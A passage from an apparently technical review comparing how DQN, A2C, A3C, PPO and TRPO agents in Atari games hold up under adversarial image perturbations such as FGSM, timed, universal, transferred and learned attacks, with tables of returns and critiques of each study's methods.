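| Qbert | DQN | 0.007 | 9,402 | 7,380 | 275 |
| Qbert | A2C | 0.006 | 13,564 | 14,394 | 193 |
| Space Invaders | DQN | 0.012 | 509 | 217 | 80 |
| Space Invaders | A2C | 0.014 | 634 | 459 | 109 |
| BeamRider | DQN | 0.014 | 2,252 | 976 | 189 |
| BeamRider | A2C | 0.014 | 15,222 | 14,939 | 280 |

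In Pong, essentially all of the loss comes from the direction of the perturbation. Noise lowered the DQN agent's score by 0.6 points and didn't lower the A2C agent's, while the attack lowered both scores by more than 41 points. Kos and Song's conclusion therefore holds in Pong, the game they used, and also applies to DQN.

The Pong result doesn't carry over to every game. In Space Invaders and BeamRider, noise alone cut the DQN agent's score by more than half. In BeamRider, where both agents faced the same ε, noise cut DQN's score by 57% and A2C's by 2%. Some of DQN's apparent weakness to adversarial attack may therefore be a weakness to any change in the image. But Qiaoben and colleagues trained their DQN agents for 10 million steps and their A2C agents for 40 million, and the DQN agent played BeamRider far worse even without noise. Longer training might have made it more tolerant of noise.

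### Choosing which frames to alter

Kos and Song next tested how often an attacker needs to interfere. Altering only every tenth frame, about 125 times per episode, wasn't very effective. But when they computed a perturbation on every tenth frame and reused it on the next nine, the attack worked as well as one that computed a new perturbation for every frame. A perturbation can evidently stay harmful while the ball and paddles move, so the attacker needs only a tenth of the gradient computations.

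In the third version, the attacker altered a frame only if the agent's estimate of future reward for the original image was above 1.4. The idea was that a high estimate means the agent is about to score. This attack altered about 120 frames per episode, slightly fewer than the fixed schedule, and was much more effective. Timing can therefore matter more than the number of altered frames. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin et al., 2017) timed attacks by how strongly the agent preferred one action to another.

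The budget in these timing experiments is uncertain. Kos and Song give ε = 0.001 in the text but label the plots 0.005. The comparison between the schedules is still valid if all of them used the same value, but the results aren't reliable evidence of what an attacker can do with 0.001.

### Training the agent on altered images

Kos and Song also let the trained A3C agent continue learning while they altered every frame. Once it was playing well again, they froze its weights and tested it under FGSM. After retraining with noise at β = 0.05, they tested at ε = 0.001, and after retraining with noise at β = 0.1, they tested at ε = 0.005 and 0.01. They also retrained with FGSM itself. After retraining at ε = 0.001, they tested at 0.005, and after retraining at 0.005, they tested at 0.001 and 0.01.

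Retraining with enough noise or FGSM made the agent resistant to FGSM, including perturbations larger or smaller than those used in retraining. Kos and Song thought retraining with FGSM might work better than retraining with noise, but called the results preliminary.

Kos and Song also mapped the agent's choices around a single frame, changing the image in small steps along the FGSM direction and a random direction perpendicular to it. The map was a patchwork, with small steps leading to different actions. Pong's six actions have only three distinct effects, but the patchwork remained after they merged equivalent actions, so it was not just harmless switching between duplicates. Retraining did not smooth it out and seemed to break it up further, which is a reason to doubt that the agent had become stable in general.

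All the attacks on the retrained agent used FGSM, and Kos and Song acknowledge that slower, optimisation-based attacks might still succeed. Later work supports their caution. According to *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Korkmaz (2023) found that even Atari agents trained with purpose-built defences remained vulnerable to perturbations along directions that don't depend on the particular agent.

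### Why these studies can't rank DQN against A3C

With FGSM on every frame, the A3C agent learned to play well again, but the DQN agents in Behzadan and Munir's follow-up did not recover. The two lines of work look comparable because both used Atari Pong and their budgets look similar, at 0.001 or 0.005 for A3C and 0.004 for DQN.

The A3C agent had 1,764 inputs per frame, and the DQN agents had 28,224 per stack of frames. Under the linear model, if the average gradients were equal, an ε of 0.004 on the DQN input would move the output about 13 times as far as an ε of 0.005 on the A3C input. The real gradients surely differ, and neither group reports them. The DQN agents might also have recovered with more training. A difference in input size or training time could therefore produce the same contrast even if the algorithms were equally robust.

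The original two papers are even less comparable. One counts changed decisions by a DQN agent in a home-made game and doesn't state the attack budget. The other plots the returns of an A3C agent in the Atari game. A changed decision also means something different for each agent. The DQN agent's three actions each had a different effect, whereas an attack on the A3C agent could swap one action for another that moves the paddle in the same way.

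Even if the two Pong experiments had been matched, they would not show whether the result holds in other games. The four-game study used the same network and attack for each algorithm, and it also found DQN more fragile in Pong.

Even a change to how DQN explores can alter which agents hold up better under attack. A variant called NoisyNet explores by adding random noise to the network's weights instead of sometimes acting at random. In the 2017 follow-up, standard DQN did better than NoisyNet under test-time attack when both had been trained under attack in Pong and Breakout. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, attacked normally trained agents in three games with almost the same FGSM budget, 1/255, and NoisyNet did better in all three.

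## DQN and A3C compared in five games when only some frames are attacked

Attacking every frame wastes most of the attacker's effort. In Pong, for example, a wrong move while the ball is on the far side of the screen usually doesn't matter, because the paddle has time to come back. Lin et al. therefore attacked a frame only when the agent strongly preferred one action to another. Kos and Song instead timed their attack by how much reward the agent expected. Lin et al. tested their attack on DQN and A3C agents in the same five games, and it harmed DQN more than A3C in most of them, but not in Pong.

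### The agents and the perturbation

The games were Pong, Seaquest, Chopper Command, Ms. Pac-Man and Qbert. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. In Qbert, it hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours. Lin et al. chose the games to cover a range of difficulty. Agents at the time played Pong better than people did, but were worse than people at Ms. Pac-Man.

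All the agents received the usual stack of four 84 × 84 images with values from 0 to 1. The A3C agents used the network from the 2016 A3C paper, and the DQN agents used the 2015 DQN network, which has an extra convolutional layer. So the two differed in architecture as well as training, unlike the agents in the four-game study. Lin et al. don't say how many agents they trained for each game or how many episodes they averaged in the timing test.

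This comparison used a slower attack instead of FGSM. The attack, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2016, searches over many steps for the smallest change to the input that makes a network give a chosen output. Here the chosen output was the agent's least preferred action, whereas FGSM only pushes the agent away from its most preferred one.

The search stopped once the largest change to any input was below 0.007, or just under two grey levels. This limit is seven times the ε of 0.001 at which Huang and colleagues reported losses of 50% or more, so the sizes of the losses in the two studies aren't comparable.

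### How the attacker decides when to strike

For an A3C agent, the attacker computes the gap between the probabilities of the most and least preferred actions:

c(s) = max π(s, a) − min π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability the agent gives to action a when it sees the screens s. The attacker alters the input only if c(s) is at least β, a threshold fixed in advance, so a higher β means fewer attacks.

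For a DQN agent, the attacker first turns the Q-values into probabilities p(a) with the softmax that Huang and colleagues used in their attack loss, also at a temperature T of 1:

c(s) = max p(a) − min p(a)

In an invented example from Pong, β is 0.5 and the ball is about to reach the paddle. An A3C agent gives "up" a probability of 0.90, "stay" 0.07 and "down" 0.03. The gap between the highest and lowest probabilities is 0.87, which is above β, so the attacker searches for a perturbation that makes "down" the preferred action. A moment earlier, when the ball was far away, the probabilities might have been 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. The gap was only 0.05, so the attacker left that frame unchanged.

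Suppose a DQN agent sees the same dangerous frame and has Q-values of 0.9 for "up", 0.6 for "stay" and −0.2 for "down". At T = 1, the softmax turns these into 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. The gap between the highest and lowest is only 0.32, so the attacker does nothing, even though the agent expects its return to be more than a point lower if it moves down instead of up. At T = 0.1, the gap would be 0.95 and the attacker would attack the frame.

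The gap also depends on the number of actions. If one action is worth 1 more than each of the others, the gap at T = 1 is 0.36 with three actions but 0.09 with the 18 available in Chopper Command. A single value of β would therefore give very different attack rates for different games and agents.

Lin et al. avoided much of this problem by trying many values of β and plotting the return against the *attack rate*, the share of time steps attacked in an episode. At an attack rate of 10%, both agents are attacked on a tenth of their time steps, even if their thresholds differ.

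The temperature still affects which frames make up that 10%. For example, one frame might have Q-values of 1, 1 and 0, and another 0.7, 0 and 0. At T = 1, the first has a slightly larger gap (0.27 against 0.25), so the attacker would choose it first. At T = 0.1, the second has a much larger gap (almost 1 against 0.5). Lin et al. report only T = 1, so some of the difference between DQN and A3C could come from how well the rule picks frames for each.

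### DQN did worse, with Pong as the exception

On average, attacking 25% of the time steps lowered the return as much as attacking all of them, though the share needed in a particular game could be higher or lower. Lin et al. plot a curve for each agent in each game but don't tabulate the scores.

They found DQN more vulnerable than A3C "in most games except Pong", which presumably means in Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. They don't say how much more vulnerable it was, or whether A3C did clearly worse than DQN in Pong or about as badly. Huang and colleagues, however, had singled out DQN as the more vulnerable agent in three games, including Pong.

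Lin et al. suggest that stronger agents may be more robust, since A3C generally scores higher than DQN on Atari games. They cite similar evidence from image classifiers, where more accurate networks tended to be harder to fool. This explanation doesn't fully account for Pong, the exception. Good agents of both kinds score close to the maximum of 21 in Pong, so A3C has little room to be the stronger player, which could explain a tie but not why A3C does clearly worse.

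Lin et al. judged robustness by the raw reward an agent still collected under attack, which favors agents that start with higher scores. Suppose an attack takes an A3C agent from 2,000 points to 500 and a DQN agent from 1,000 to 400. The A3C agent still has more points, but it has lost 75% of its score and the DQN agent only 60%. If A3C had higher clean returns in the four games where it seemed more robust, that may be a simpler explanation for part of its lead under attack.

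Later evidence also suggests that a high score does not necessarily make an agent robust. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) altered a few pixels at a time in six games. In Space Invaders, their A2C agent scored higher than their DQN agent without an attack, but the A2C agent's score fell faster as they altered more pixels.

Lin et al. also tested an "enchanting attack", which is meant to steer the agent to a particular screen a given number of steps later. A separate network predicts future screens, a planner finds a sequence of actions that should lead to the target, and the attacker perturbs each input to make the agent take the next planned action. With targets less than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games.

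This attack worked on both DQN and A3C agents, and Lin et al. don't rank the two. It was less successful in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies appear at random and the screen predictions were less accurate. An agent could seem robust in those games because the attacker planned badly, so the test is a poor way to compare algorithms.

### The timed attack repeated on newer agents

Nine years later, He and colleagues compared the timed attack with other methods in all of the original games except Ms. Pac-Man. Their DQN and A3C agents had the same architecture. The table shows average returns over ten runs in which the attacker used the agent's own network. The normalised returns for Pong, Seaquest and Chopper Command use the random-play scores given earlier. For Qbert, the table gives the attacked return divided by the clean one, which is an upper limit on the normalised return.

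| Game | DQN clean | DQN attacked | A3C clean | A3C attacked | DQN normalised | A3C normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19.8 | −17.9 | 21.0 | −10.8 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Seaquest | 2,385 | 150 | 2,857 | 222 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Qbert | 17,891 | 543 | 21,840 | 569 | at most 0.03 | at most 0.03 |
| Chopper Command | 3,556 | 1,181 | 3,864 | 1,098 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Here, DQN did worst relative to A3C in Pong, the exception in 2017. In Chopper Command, the A3C agent started with more points than the DQN agent but finished with fewer. In Seaquest and Qbert, both agents lost nearly all their points, and the remaining differences are too small to mean much.

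These results don't refute the 2017 ones, because He and colleagues give neither the threshold nor the attack rate. If the rule picked out fewer frames for the A3C agent in Pong, that alone could explain its higher score. The timed attack was also weaker than attacking every frame with FGSM, which lowered the same A3C agent's score to −20.4. He and colleagues attribute the timed attack's weakness to the difficulty of finding the critical moments.

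### Two or three altered frames for each lost ball

The timing rule depends only on how strongly the agent prefers an action at that moment, and a strong preference doesn't always mean that a mistake would do much damage. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict that damage directly. They didn't test DQN. Their Atari tests used A3C agents playing Pong and Breakout, a game in which the agent bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks.

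Their *critical point attack* uses a network trained to predict the contents of the game's memory, which include the positions of the ball and paddle. At each step, the attacker:

1. predicts what will happen if the agent plays normally;
2. predicts what would happen under every possible sequence of wrong actions over the next few steps;
3. scores each outcome by the distance between the paddle and the ball, multiplied by the probability that the ball is heading for the agent's edge of the screen;
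4. attacks if some sequence changes this score by more than a set threshold.

The attacker then uses the Carlini–Wagner method to make the agent carry out the chosen sequence. Altering two steps was enough to make the agent miss the ball in either Pong or Breakout. The rule from Lin et al. needed at least six altered steps in Pong and five in Breakout to do the same. All results are averages over 20 random seeds.

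These counts seem to apply to a single lost ball rather than a whole episode. Sun and colleagues give attack rates for the older rule of 9.0% in Pong and 4.5% in Breakout. Six steps at 9.0% means about 67 steps of play, and five at 4.5% about 111. An episode of Pong lasts until one side has 21 points, so making the agent lose all 21 would take at least 42 altered steps, which is still very few but far more than two.

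The critical point attack requires someone to write a damage score for each game. Sun and colleagues also tried an *antagonist attack*, which needs no such score. They trained a second agent to choose when to attack and which wrong action to cause, and rewarded it whenever the victim lost reward. The antagonist attack needed three steps per life in both games.

They trained this attacking agent with PPO, so PPO appears in their Atari experiments only in the attacker. The PPO agents they attacked controlled simulated robots, and altering between one and five steps sharply reduced those agents' rewards. Those tasks have continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a joint, so the results don't show how PPO ranks against A3C on Atari.

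A driving simulator test helps explain why the older timing rule needs more steps. Sun and colleagues trained an A3C agent to choose among seven steering positions. The timing rule had to attack about 80 of the 400 steps in an episode to do as much harm as attacking one well-chosen step. Its attacks tended to fall on straight stretches of road, where the agent strongly preferred one steering position but a brief error did little harm. The critical point attack tended to fall on the approach to a corner, where the car was less stable.

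### DQN and PPO when a handful of frames are altered

Qu and colleagues attacked DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR agents in the same six Atari games, altering only some frames. The games were Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Qbert and BeamRider. ACKTR is another policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. The agents came pretrained from a public collection, and all had the same network architecture and 40 million steps of training.

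Qu and colleagues' attack changes between one and ten pixels by any amount. It chooses the pixels with a genetic algorithm, which improves the choice by trial and error based on how the action probabilities respond, without using gradients. For DQN, they again turned the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax. A black pixel can become white, so these perturbations resemble the fake ball in Huang and colleagues' ℓ1 attack more than a faint FGSM pattern.

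The attacker attacks a frame only when the entropy of the agent's action probabilities is below a threshold. The entropy is scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means that all actions are equally likely. Like the rule from Lin et al., this picks the moments when the agent seems sure of what to do.

In Breakout, altering a single pixel in an average of six frames reduced the DQN agent's score from 224 points to 13.7. Episodes averaged about 535 frames, so the attacker altered roughly 1% of them. Breakout gives the player five lives, so six frames is little more than one per life. With the same threshold, the attacker altered 27 frames for the PPO agent, whose score also fell significantly. Because the threshold determined how many frames the attacker altered, this doesn't show that PPO could have withstood an attack on only six.

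In Pong and Seaquest, the comparison seemed to favour DQN. As Qu and colleagues raised the threshold, PPO's score fell early, while DQN's stayed fairly stable until the threshold was close to 1. They attribute this to the softmax, which leads the rule to select far fewer DQN frames at any given threshold. The same happens with the invented Pong frame from earlier, whose scaled entropy is 0.35 for the A3C agent and 0.92 for the DQN agent, so a threshold of 0.5 would expose only the A3C agent to attack. A fair test would attack the same number of frames for each agent and let the threshold vary.

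## PPO joins the comparison: tests with precomputed and transferred perturbations

The few-pixel attack by Qu and colleagues couldn't show whether PPO or DQN was more robust, because it altered a different number of frames for each. Two other studies attacked DQN and PPO agents in the same Atari games over the same range of budgets. In one, the attacker prepared a single perturbation in advance and added it to every input. In the other, the attacker didn't know the agent's weights, so it computed perturbations on a substitute network and transferred them to the agent. An agent may resist only one of these attacks, because the prepared perturbation has to work on new screens, while the transferred ones have to work on a network the attacker has never seen.

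### One perturbation for the whole game

FGSM needs a new gradient for every decision. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, timed this in Pong. Each perturbation took 1.3 milliseconds to compute against DQN, which needed 0.4 milliseconds to choose an action. Against PPO and A2C, computing the perturbation took 2.1 milliseconds and choosing an action took 0.9. They conclude that FGSM is too slow for a real-time attack. At normal game speed, however, decisions are 67 milliseconds apart, so this conclusion assumes that the attacker can't delay the image by even a millisecond or two. Adding a precomputed perturbation takes only 0.027 milliseconds.

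Their two main attacks, UAP-S and UAP-O, adapt a method from image classification called universal adversarial perturbation, which looks for one pattern that changes a network's answer on almost any input. The attacker copies the agent's weights and records one episode of normal play, then:

1. keeps only the recorded inputs on which the agent has a fairly strong preference among its actions;
2. adds the current pattern, which starts out blank, to each of these inputs in turn;
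3. if the agent's action stays the same, finds the smallest further change that would alter it, and adds that change to the pattern;
4. trims the pattern so that no value in it exceeds ε;
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 until the pattern changes the agent's action on at least 95% of the inputs, or until a set number of rounds has passed.

In the first step, the attacker measures preference by the variance of the softmax outputs and keeps inputs for which this variance is at least the agent's average. The threshold therefore adjusts to each agent, unlike the fixed thresholds in the few-pixel attack.

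The third step uses DeepFool, an algorithm that treats the network as linear near the current input. It estimates the distance to a rival action by dividing the action margin by the length of the margin's gradient. Suppose one rival is 0.5 behind the preferred action with a gradient of length 1, and another is 0.8 behind with a gradient of length 4. The distances are 0.5 and 0.2, so DeepFool moves the input towards the second rival, even though the agent ranks it lower. FGSM's loss instead gives more weight to whichever rival is more likely.

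UAP-S uses a different pattern for each of the four frames in the stack, so a perturbation designed for the newest frame is usually wrong once that frame has moved back a place. UAP-O uses the same pattern for all four, which makes the attack easier to carry out because the attacker can alter each frame once, as it arrives, and the alteration stays correct. However, UAP-O is less flexible. Tekgul and colleagues show that the single pattern closest to four different ones is their average. If the four patterns faked motion by brightening a spot in the newest frame and darkening it equally in an older one, those changes would cancel out in the average.

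They also tested OSFW, an earlier attack by Xiao and colleagues, which averages FGSM's gradients over several inputs before taking the sign:

r = ε · sign((1/k) Σ ∇J(sᵢ))

Here r is the perturbation, the sum runs over the first k inputs of the episode, and J is the same kind of loss as in FGSM. The attacker has to pause the game to compute r, then adds it to the inputs for the rest of that episode. Tekgul and colleagues' own version, OSFW(U), computes r from the recorded episode and reuses it in all later episodes.

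The table compares the five attacks on the DQN agent in Pong, whose clean return was 21.0, at ε = 0.01.

| Attack | When the pattern changes | Computing time | Attacked return |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Every decision | 1.3 milliseconds per decision | −21.0 |
| OSFW | Once per episode | 5.3 seconds, with the game paused | −20.0 |
| OSFW(U) | Never | 5.3 seconds in advance | −21.0 |
| UAP-S | Never | 36 seconds in advance | −21.0 |
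| UAP-O | Never | 138 seconds in advance | −19.8 |

A fixed pattern that takes a minute or two to prepare therefore does about as much damage in Pong as a new gradient computed for every decision, at least at this perturbation budget. UAP-S and UAP-O also changed the image less than FGSM did, because they search for a small change and don't always use the whole budget.

### Nine agents in Pong, Breakout and Freeway

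Tekgul and colleagues trained one DQN, one A2C and one PPO agent for each of three games, Pong, Breakout and Freeway. All nine agents used the 2015 DQN architecture and the usual input format. Perturbation budgets went up to 0.01, about two and a half grey levels, and each return is an average over ten episodes. They plot the A2C and PPO returns but don't tabulate them.

Random noise within these budgets caused no significant drop in any game. FGSM did the most damage, cutting returns by up to 100% at very small budgets. UAP-S came second in almost every case, and at ε = 0.004 or more it cut every agent's return by over half. A drop of that size is weak evidence of failure in Pong, where an agent can lose half its raw score and keep most of its skill.

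At ε = 0.01 the damage was much clearer:

- **Pong:** every attack destroyed the play of all three agents.
- **Breakout:** the result was the same, and some attacked episodes ended after only 112 steps.
- **Freeway:** the DQN and A2C agents collapsed under every attack, but the PPO agent did not.

At a budget of 0.01, PPO lost less than DQN in Freeway. In Pong and Breakout, neither had any skill left, so we can't rank them from these results. Smaller budgets could have shown a difference, but Tekgul and colleagues discuss how the attacks differ at those budgets and don't rank the algorithms.

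### What the PPO agent in Freeway withstood

Tekgul and colleagues single out the PPO agent in Freeway but don't list every attack it survived. UAP-S cut its return by more than half, so the agent didn't resist every attack. It most clearly resisted OSFW(U), which left its average return high and in some episodes changed only 20–30% of its actions.

Tekgul and colleagues also built a detector that compares how often one action follows another with the agent's normal behaviour, and raises an alarm when the pattern looks unusual. For the PPO agent in Freeway, it caught FGSM, UAP-S and UAP-O in every episode, but OSFW in only half of them and OSFW(U) in 60%. The first three attacks therefore changed the agent's behaviour noticeably, while the two that averaged gradients often didn't.

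Averaging works well when the gradients from different screens point the same way. If brightening a pixel hurts the agent on half the screens and helps it on the rest, the average is close to zero, but the sign function still turns it into a full step of ε in one direction or the other. Tekgul and colleagues suggest that OSFW failed to gather enough information about this PPO agent for its perturbation to work on the rest of the episode. If so, the agent's weak points varied from screen to screen. That would protect it against some fixed patterns, but there is no reason to expect it to protect against FGSM, which computes a new perturbation for each screen.

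Freeway may also be forgiving for an agent that moves up most of the time, because a wrong action delays the chicken only briefly. But DQN and A2C collapsed on the same game, so this can't be the whole explanation unless the PPO agent relied on that simple strategy more than they did. With only one PPO agent for Freeway, we also can't tell whether a second training run would have produced an equally robust one.

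PPO can also look robust because the attack targets the wrong output. Tekgul and colleagues attacked PPO agents controlling two simulated robots by perturbing the inputs to lower the network's estimate of future reward, without using the policy's output. They note that a lower estimate doesn't necessarily lead to a worse action, and that this kind of attack needs an ε of 0.2 or more to be effective. The robots' inputs aren't pixels, so we can't compare that ε with the Atari values. But a PPO network for Atari also outputs both a policy and an estimate of future reward, so the choice of target could matter there too.

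### PPO lost more than A2C under FGSM

*Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (2024) compares pretrained PPO and A2C agents from RL Baselines3 Zoo, a public collection, under FGSM in Atari games. When the attack was constant, A2C tended to be more robust. In some games, including Qbert and Space Invaders, PPO had much lower returns than A2C at the largest perturbation budgets. These results are evidence against the idea that PPO's cautious updates make its agents at least as robust as those trained with A2C.

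According to the collection's scores, PPO plays better than A2C in all of these games when there is no attack. In Qbert and Space Invaders, PPO therefore started with a higher score than A2C but had a lower one under attack. Raw returns usually favour the agent with the higher clean score, which here is PPO. PPO's normalised return must also be lower than A2C's in those two games, provided the agents still scored above random play.

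PPO did slightly better than A2C when the attacks came at random moments, but the difference wasn't significant. The PPO agents seemed able to recover and choose good actions once the images were clean again. An agent that plays well can make up for a few bad moves, so a test that leaves many frames clean measures both skill and resistance to attack. These experiments didn't include DQN, so they don't show whether PPO is more or less resistant than DQN.

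In a more recent comparison of DQN and PPO, a weak agent appeared robust. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on reinforcement learning agents, includes LunarLander, a simple game in which the agent lands a spacecraft using eight numbers as input rather than an image. On a scale where 1 means no loss of return across the budgets tested, DQN scored 0.793 under FGSM and PPO scored 1.282, as if the attack had improved its play. *RoAd-RL* attributes PPO's score to the agent playing barely better than a weak baseline, so that small disturbances sometimes helped it.

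In a highway-driving task from the same benchmark, PPO scored 1.000 under FGSM at every budget. An agent that always took the same action would get the same result. Neither task is an Atari game, but the same caution applies to Atari results. The PPO agent in Freeway at least had a clean return similar to a standard implementation's, so poor play is unlikely to explain its resistance.

### How an attack can fail to transfer

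An attacker who doesn't know an agent's weights has to compute the gradient on another network, and the attack can fail because the two networks differ. In the earlier worked example of a linear model, a white-box attack shifted the output by 1.13. If the substitute's gradient has the same sign as the agent's for 60% of the inputs, and all the gradients are equally large, then 60% of the changes push the output the right way and 40% push it the wrong way. The output shifts by only a fifth as much, about 0.23. The agent is no less fragile, but the attacker would need a perturbation five times as large to do the same harm.

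Researchers can even search for perturbations that transfer badly. *FLARE* (2023) describes a way to recognise stolen copies of an agent by finding universal patterns that fool the original on any input but don't fool independently trained agents, even those with the same architecture. The search favours patterns that have a high success rate on the original and transfer little. An independently trained agent that isn't fooled by such a pattern may well have an equally damaging one of its own, so we can't infer white-box robustness from resistance to a transferred attack.

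### Attacks by an eavesdropper

When Huang and colleagues tested transfer, the attacker could train a substitute agent on the game. Inkawhich and colleagues assume an attacker who can't play the game but can read and alter the images sent to the agent, and can only eavesdrop on the actions, the rewards, both, or neither. They give the example of a vehicle that sends its camera images over a wireless network to a server and receives its instructions on a separate, possibly encrypted, channel.

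The attacker trains a *proxy*, a network that learns a task related to the agent's own. Inkawhich and colleagues compared these proxies with a surrogate, an agent of the same design trained on the game itself.

| What the attacker sees | What the proxy learns to predict | Effect compared with the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | The next image | Weaker in general, but about equal in Breakout |
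| Images and rewards | Total future reward, with later rewards counting less | Usually needs a larger ε to match it |
| Images and actions | The agent's next action | About equal in all four games |

The games were Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. Each proxy trained for 2.5 million iterations on recordings of the agent's play. The action-predicting network used the small 2013 DQN architecture, which differed from the target's, so the attacker didn't need to know the target's design. Inkawhich and colleagues then perturbed every input at five perturbation budgets, using FGSM and its ℓ2 version, and averaged the returns over ten episodes.

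Predicting actions gives the attacker an ordinary FGSM loss. The other two proxies output numbers rather than action probabilities, and the attacker has no correct answer to push them away from. If the attacker uses the proxy's own prediction as the answer, the error is zero and so is the gradient. Inkawhich and colleagues solve this by adding a small constant c to the prediction. With a squared error, the loss for an image x near the original x₀ is

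J = (f(x) − f(x₀) − c)²

where f is the proxy's prediction. At x₀, its gradient is −2c · ∇f(x₀). If c is positive, raising J lowers the prediction, so the attack on the reward-predicting proxy amounts to making the situation look worse than it is. The calculation doesn't involve actions at all, yet the resulting perturbation still misleads an agent that has learned to watch the same objects. Maps of what each network relied on in Seaquest support this. The reward predictor focused mostly on the objects around the submarine, while the action predictor's map was the most similar to the agent's.

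The image-predicting proxy did well in Breakout, where the current frame and the agent's move fully determine the next frame. In Pong, the proxy must also predict the opponent's moves, which makes its estimate of the agent's policy noisier. The attacks still worked to some extent without any information about the agent's goal.

All these attacks, including the transferred ones, reduced the returns of both DQN and PPO agents. Inkawhich and colleagues don't say which algorithm lost more at a given budget, and their results don't establish it because they plot the two separately and give no table of returns.

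The target agents also had some defense against the attacks, because Inkawhich and colleagues trained them all with noisy images. They did this to make sure that any later losses came from the direction of the perturbation, which is a sensible control for a study of transfer. But it complicates the comparison between DQN and PPO, because the noise training may have helped one more than the other, and agents trained without it might rank differently.

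Inkawhich and colleagues also tried an iterative version of FGSM with momentum, which takes several steps and carries over part of the previous direction each time. It did no better against the agent than single-step FGSM. They suggest that the extra steps overfit the perturbation to the proxy, whose gradients only roughly match the agent's. A method that looks stronger in white-box tests can therefore lose its advantage in transfer.

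An attacker who can eavesdrop on both actions and rewards can also choose when to attack. For each possible action, one network predicts the next image and the reward predictor estimates that image's value. If the values differ a lot, the attacker perturbs the current image. In tests of 30,000 steps on both DQN and PPO agents, this worked clearly better than attacking at random moments, but not as well as timing based on a surrogate that had learned from the game itself.

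### A black-box attack that was no better than noise

Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) reached a much less alarming result for a similar attacker in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*. They tested DQN, A2C and Rainbow, which combines DQN with several later improvements, but not PPO. Their results therefore can't show whether PPO loses more or less than DQN, but they bear on how much we can learn about any agent from a transferred attack.

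The attacker doesn't know the agent's weights, architecture or training algorithm, and can't play the game. The attacker trains a network on recordings of 500 episodes to predict the agent's next action, or its next ten, from recent images and actions. For DQN, the single-action predictions were right 97% of the time in Pong and 86% in Space Invaders. The attacker uses this network to compute FGSM or PGD perturbations, and can perturb only the newest image because the agent has already received the older ones.

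Zhao and colleagues compared these attacks with Gaussian noise of the same ℓ2 size. For Atari, they plotted returns only for DQN, averaged over 20 runs. Returns fell as the perturbations grew, but neither FGSM nor PGD lowered them significantly more than noise did. An ℓ2 size of 0.8 was enough to make the agent fail in Pong, while Space Invaders required at least 4.0. Spread evenly over the 7,056 pixels of one image, these perturbations would change each pixel by about 0.0095 and 0.048 respectively, or roughly 2.5 and 12 grey levels.

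The noise result is odd because Tekgul and colleagues' agents withstood random noise of up to 0.01 in Pong. It also doesn't fit the linear model well. If the substitute's gradient had the right sign for just 51% of the 7,056 pixels, its perturbation should still move the output about 1.7 times as far as typical noise. The DQN agents that Zhao and colleagues trained may have been unusually sensitive to any disturbance of this size, and a better direction can't do much more damage if noise already ruins an agent's play.

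Another reason is that the attack made its own substitute less reliable. The prediction network had learned only from normal play, and the agent's mistakes led it into situations that rarely appeared in the recordings. Zhao and colleagues noticed that the attacks weakened as an episode went on, and suggest this as the cause. Inkawhich and colleagues' action predictor had the same limitation but performed about as well as a surrogate, so the problem doesn't always spoil the attack.

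Zhao and colleagues argue that earlier studies should have used random noise as a baseline. The criticism applies to Huang and colleagues but not to Kos and Song, who included noise and found FGSM far more damaging.

Changing more actions didn't guarantee a lower score either. In CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, for all three algorithms FGSM and PGD changed the agent's action more often than noise did but didn't lower the score significantly more.

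The transferred perturbations were more useful for what Zhao and colleagues call a *time-bomb attack*, in which the attacker alters one image to change the agent's action several steps later. They trained the prediction network on a DQN agent and attacked A2C and Rainbow agents in Pong and Space Invaders. The attack changed the chosen action more often for A2C than for Rainbow, even though Rainbow is more closely related to DQN. They attribute this to Rainbow being a more complex algorithm. With ε = 0.3, or about 76 grey levels, a person could easily see the perturbation, and the agent's changed behaviour often did little harm to its score.

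## How undefended agents score under stronger attacks in later studies

The newest test of all four algorithms found almost no difference between them. In 2026, He and colleagues attacked undefended DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO agents in Breakout with FGSM and several *learned attacks*, in which the attacker trains its own network to find the perturbations that reduce the agent's score the most over time. The table gives average returns over ten runs, with the attacker using the agent's own network.

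| Attack | DQN | A3C | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 355.8 | 384.5 | 415.6 | 426.6 |
| FGSM | 34.3 | 35.5 | 34.6 | 40.6 |
| PA-AD (learned) | 46.4 | 53.9 | 48.0 | 65.7 |
| AdvRL-GAN (learned) | 32.4 | 9.1 | 34.0 | 38.2 |
| TSGE (learned) | 6.4 | 15.3 | 25.5 | 34.3 |
| AAT (learned) | 6.6 | 8.2 | 6.0 | 6.9 |

FGSM left each agent with 8% to 10% of its clean return. Random play earns only a point or two in Breakout, so these percentages are close to normalised returns. The four FGSM scores differ by at most about six points, and each agent's score varied by about four points between runs, so the agents can't be ranked on these scores. When the attacker computed FGSM on a substitute network, the agents kept 30% to 34% of their clean returns, again with no clear difference between them.

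Under some of the learned attacks, some agents do seem to score worse than others, but the order depends on the attack. Under TSGE, DQN did worst, followed by A3C, TRPO and PPO. Under AdvRL-GAN, A3C did far worse than the other three. A fairer figure is each agent's lowest score under any attack, which is 6.4 for DQN, 8.2 for A3C, 6.0 for TRPO and 6.9 for PPO. Most of these lowest scores come from AAT, which He and colleagues propose. AAT generates each perturbation from the recent history of images, actions and earlier perturbations, and favours perturbations that did unusually well in similar situations.

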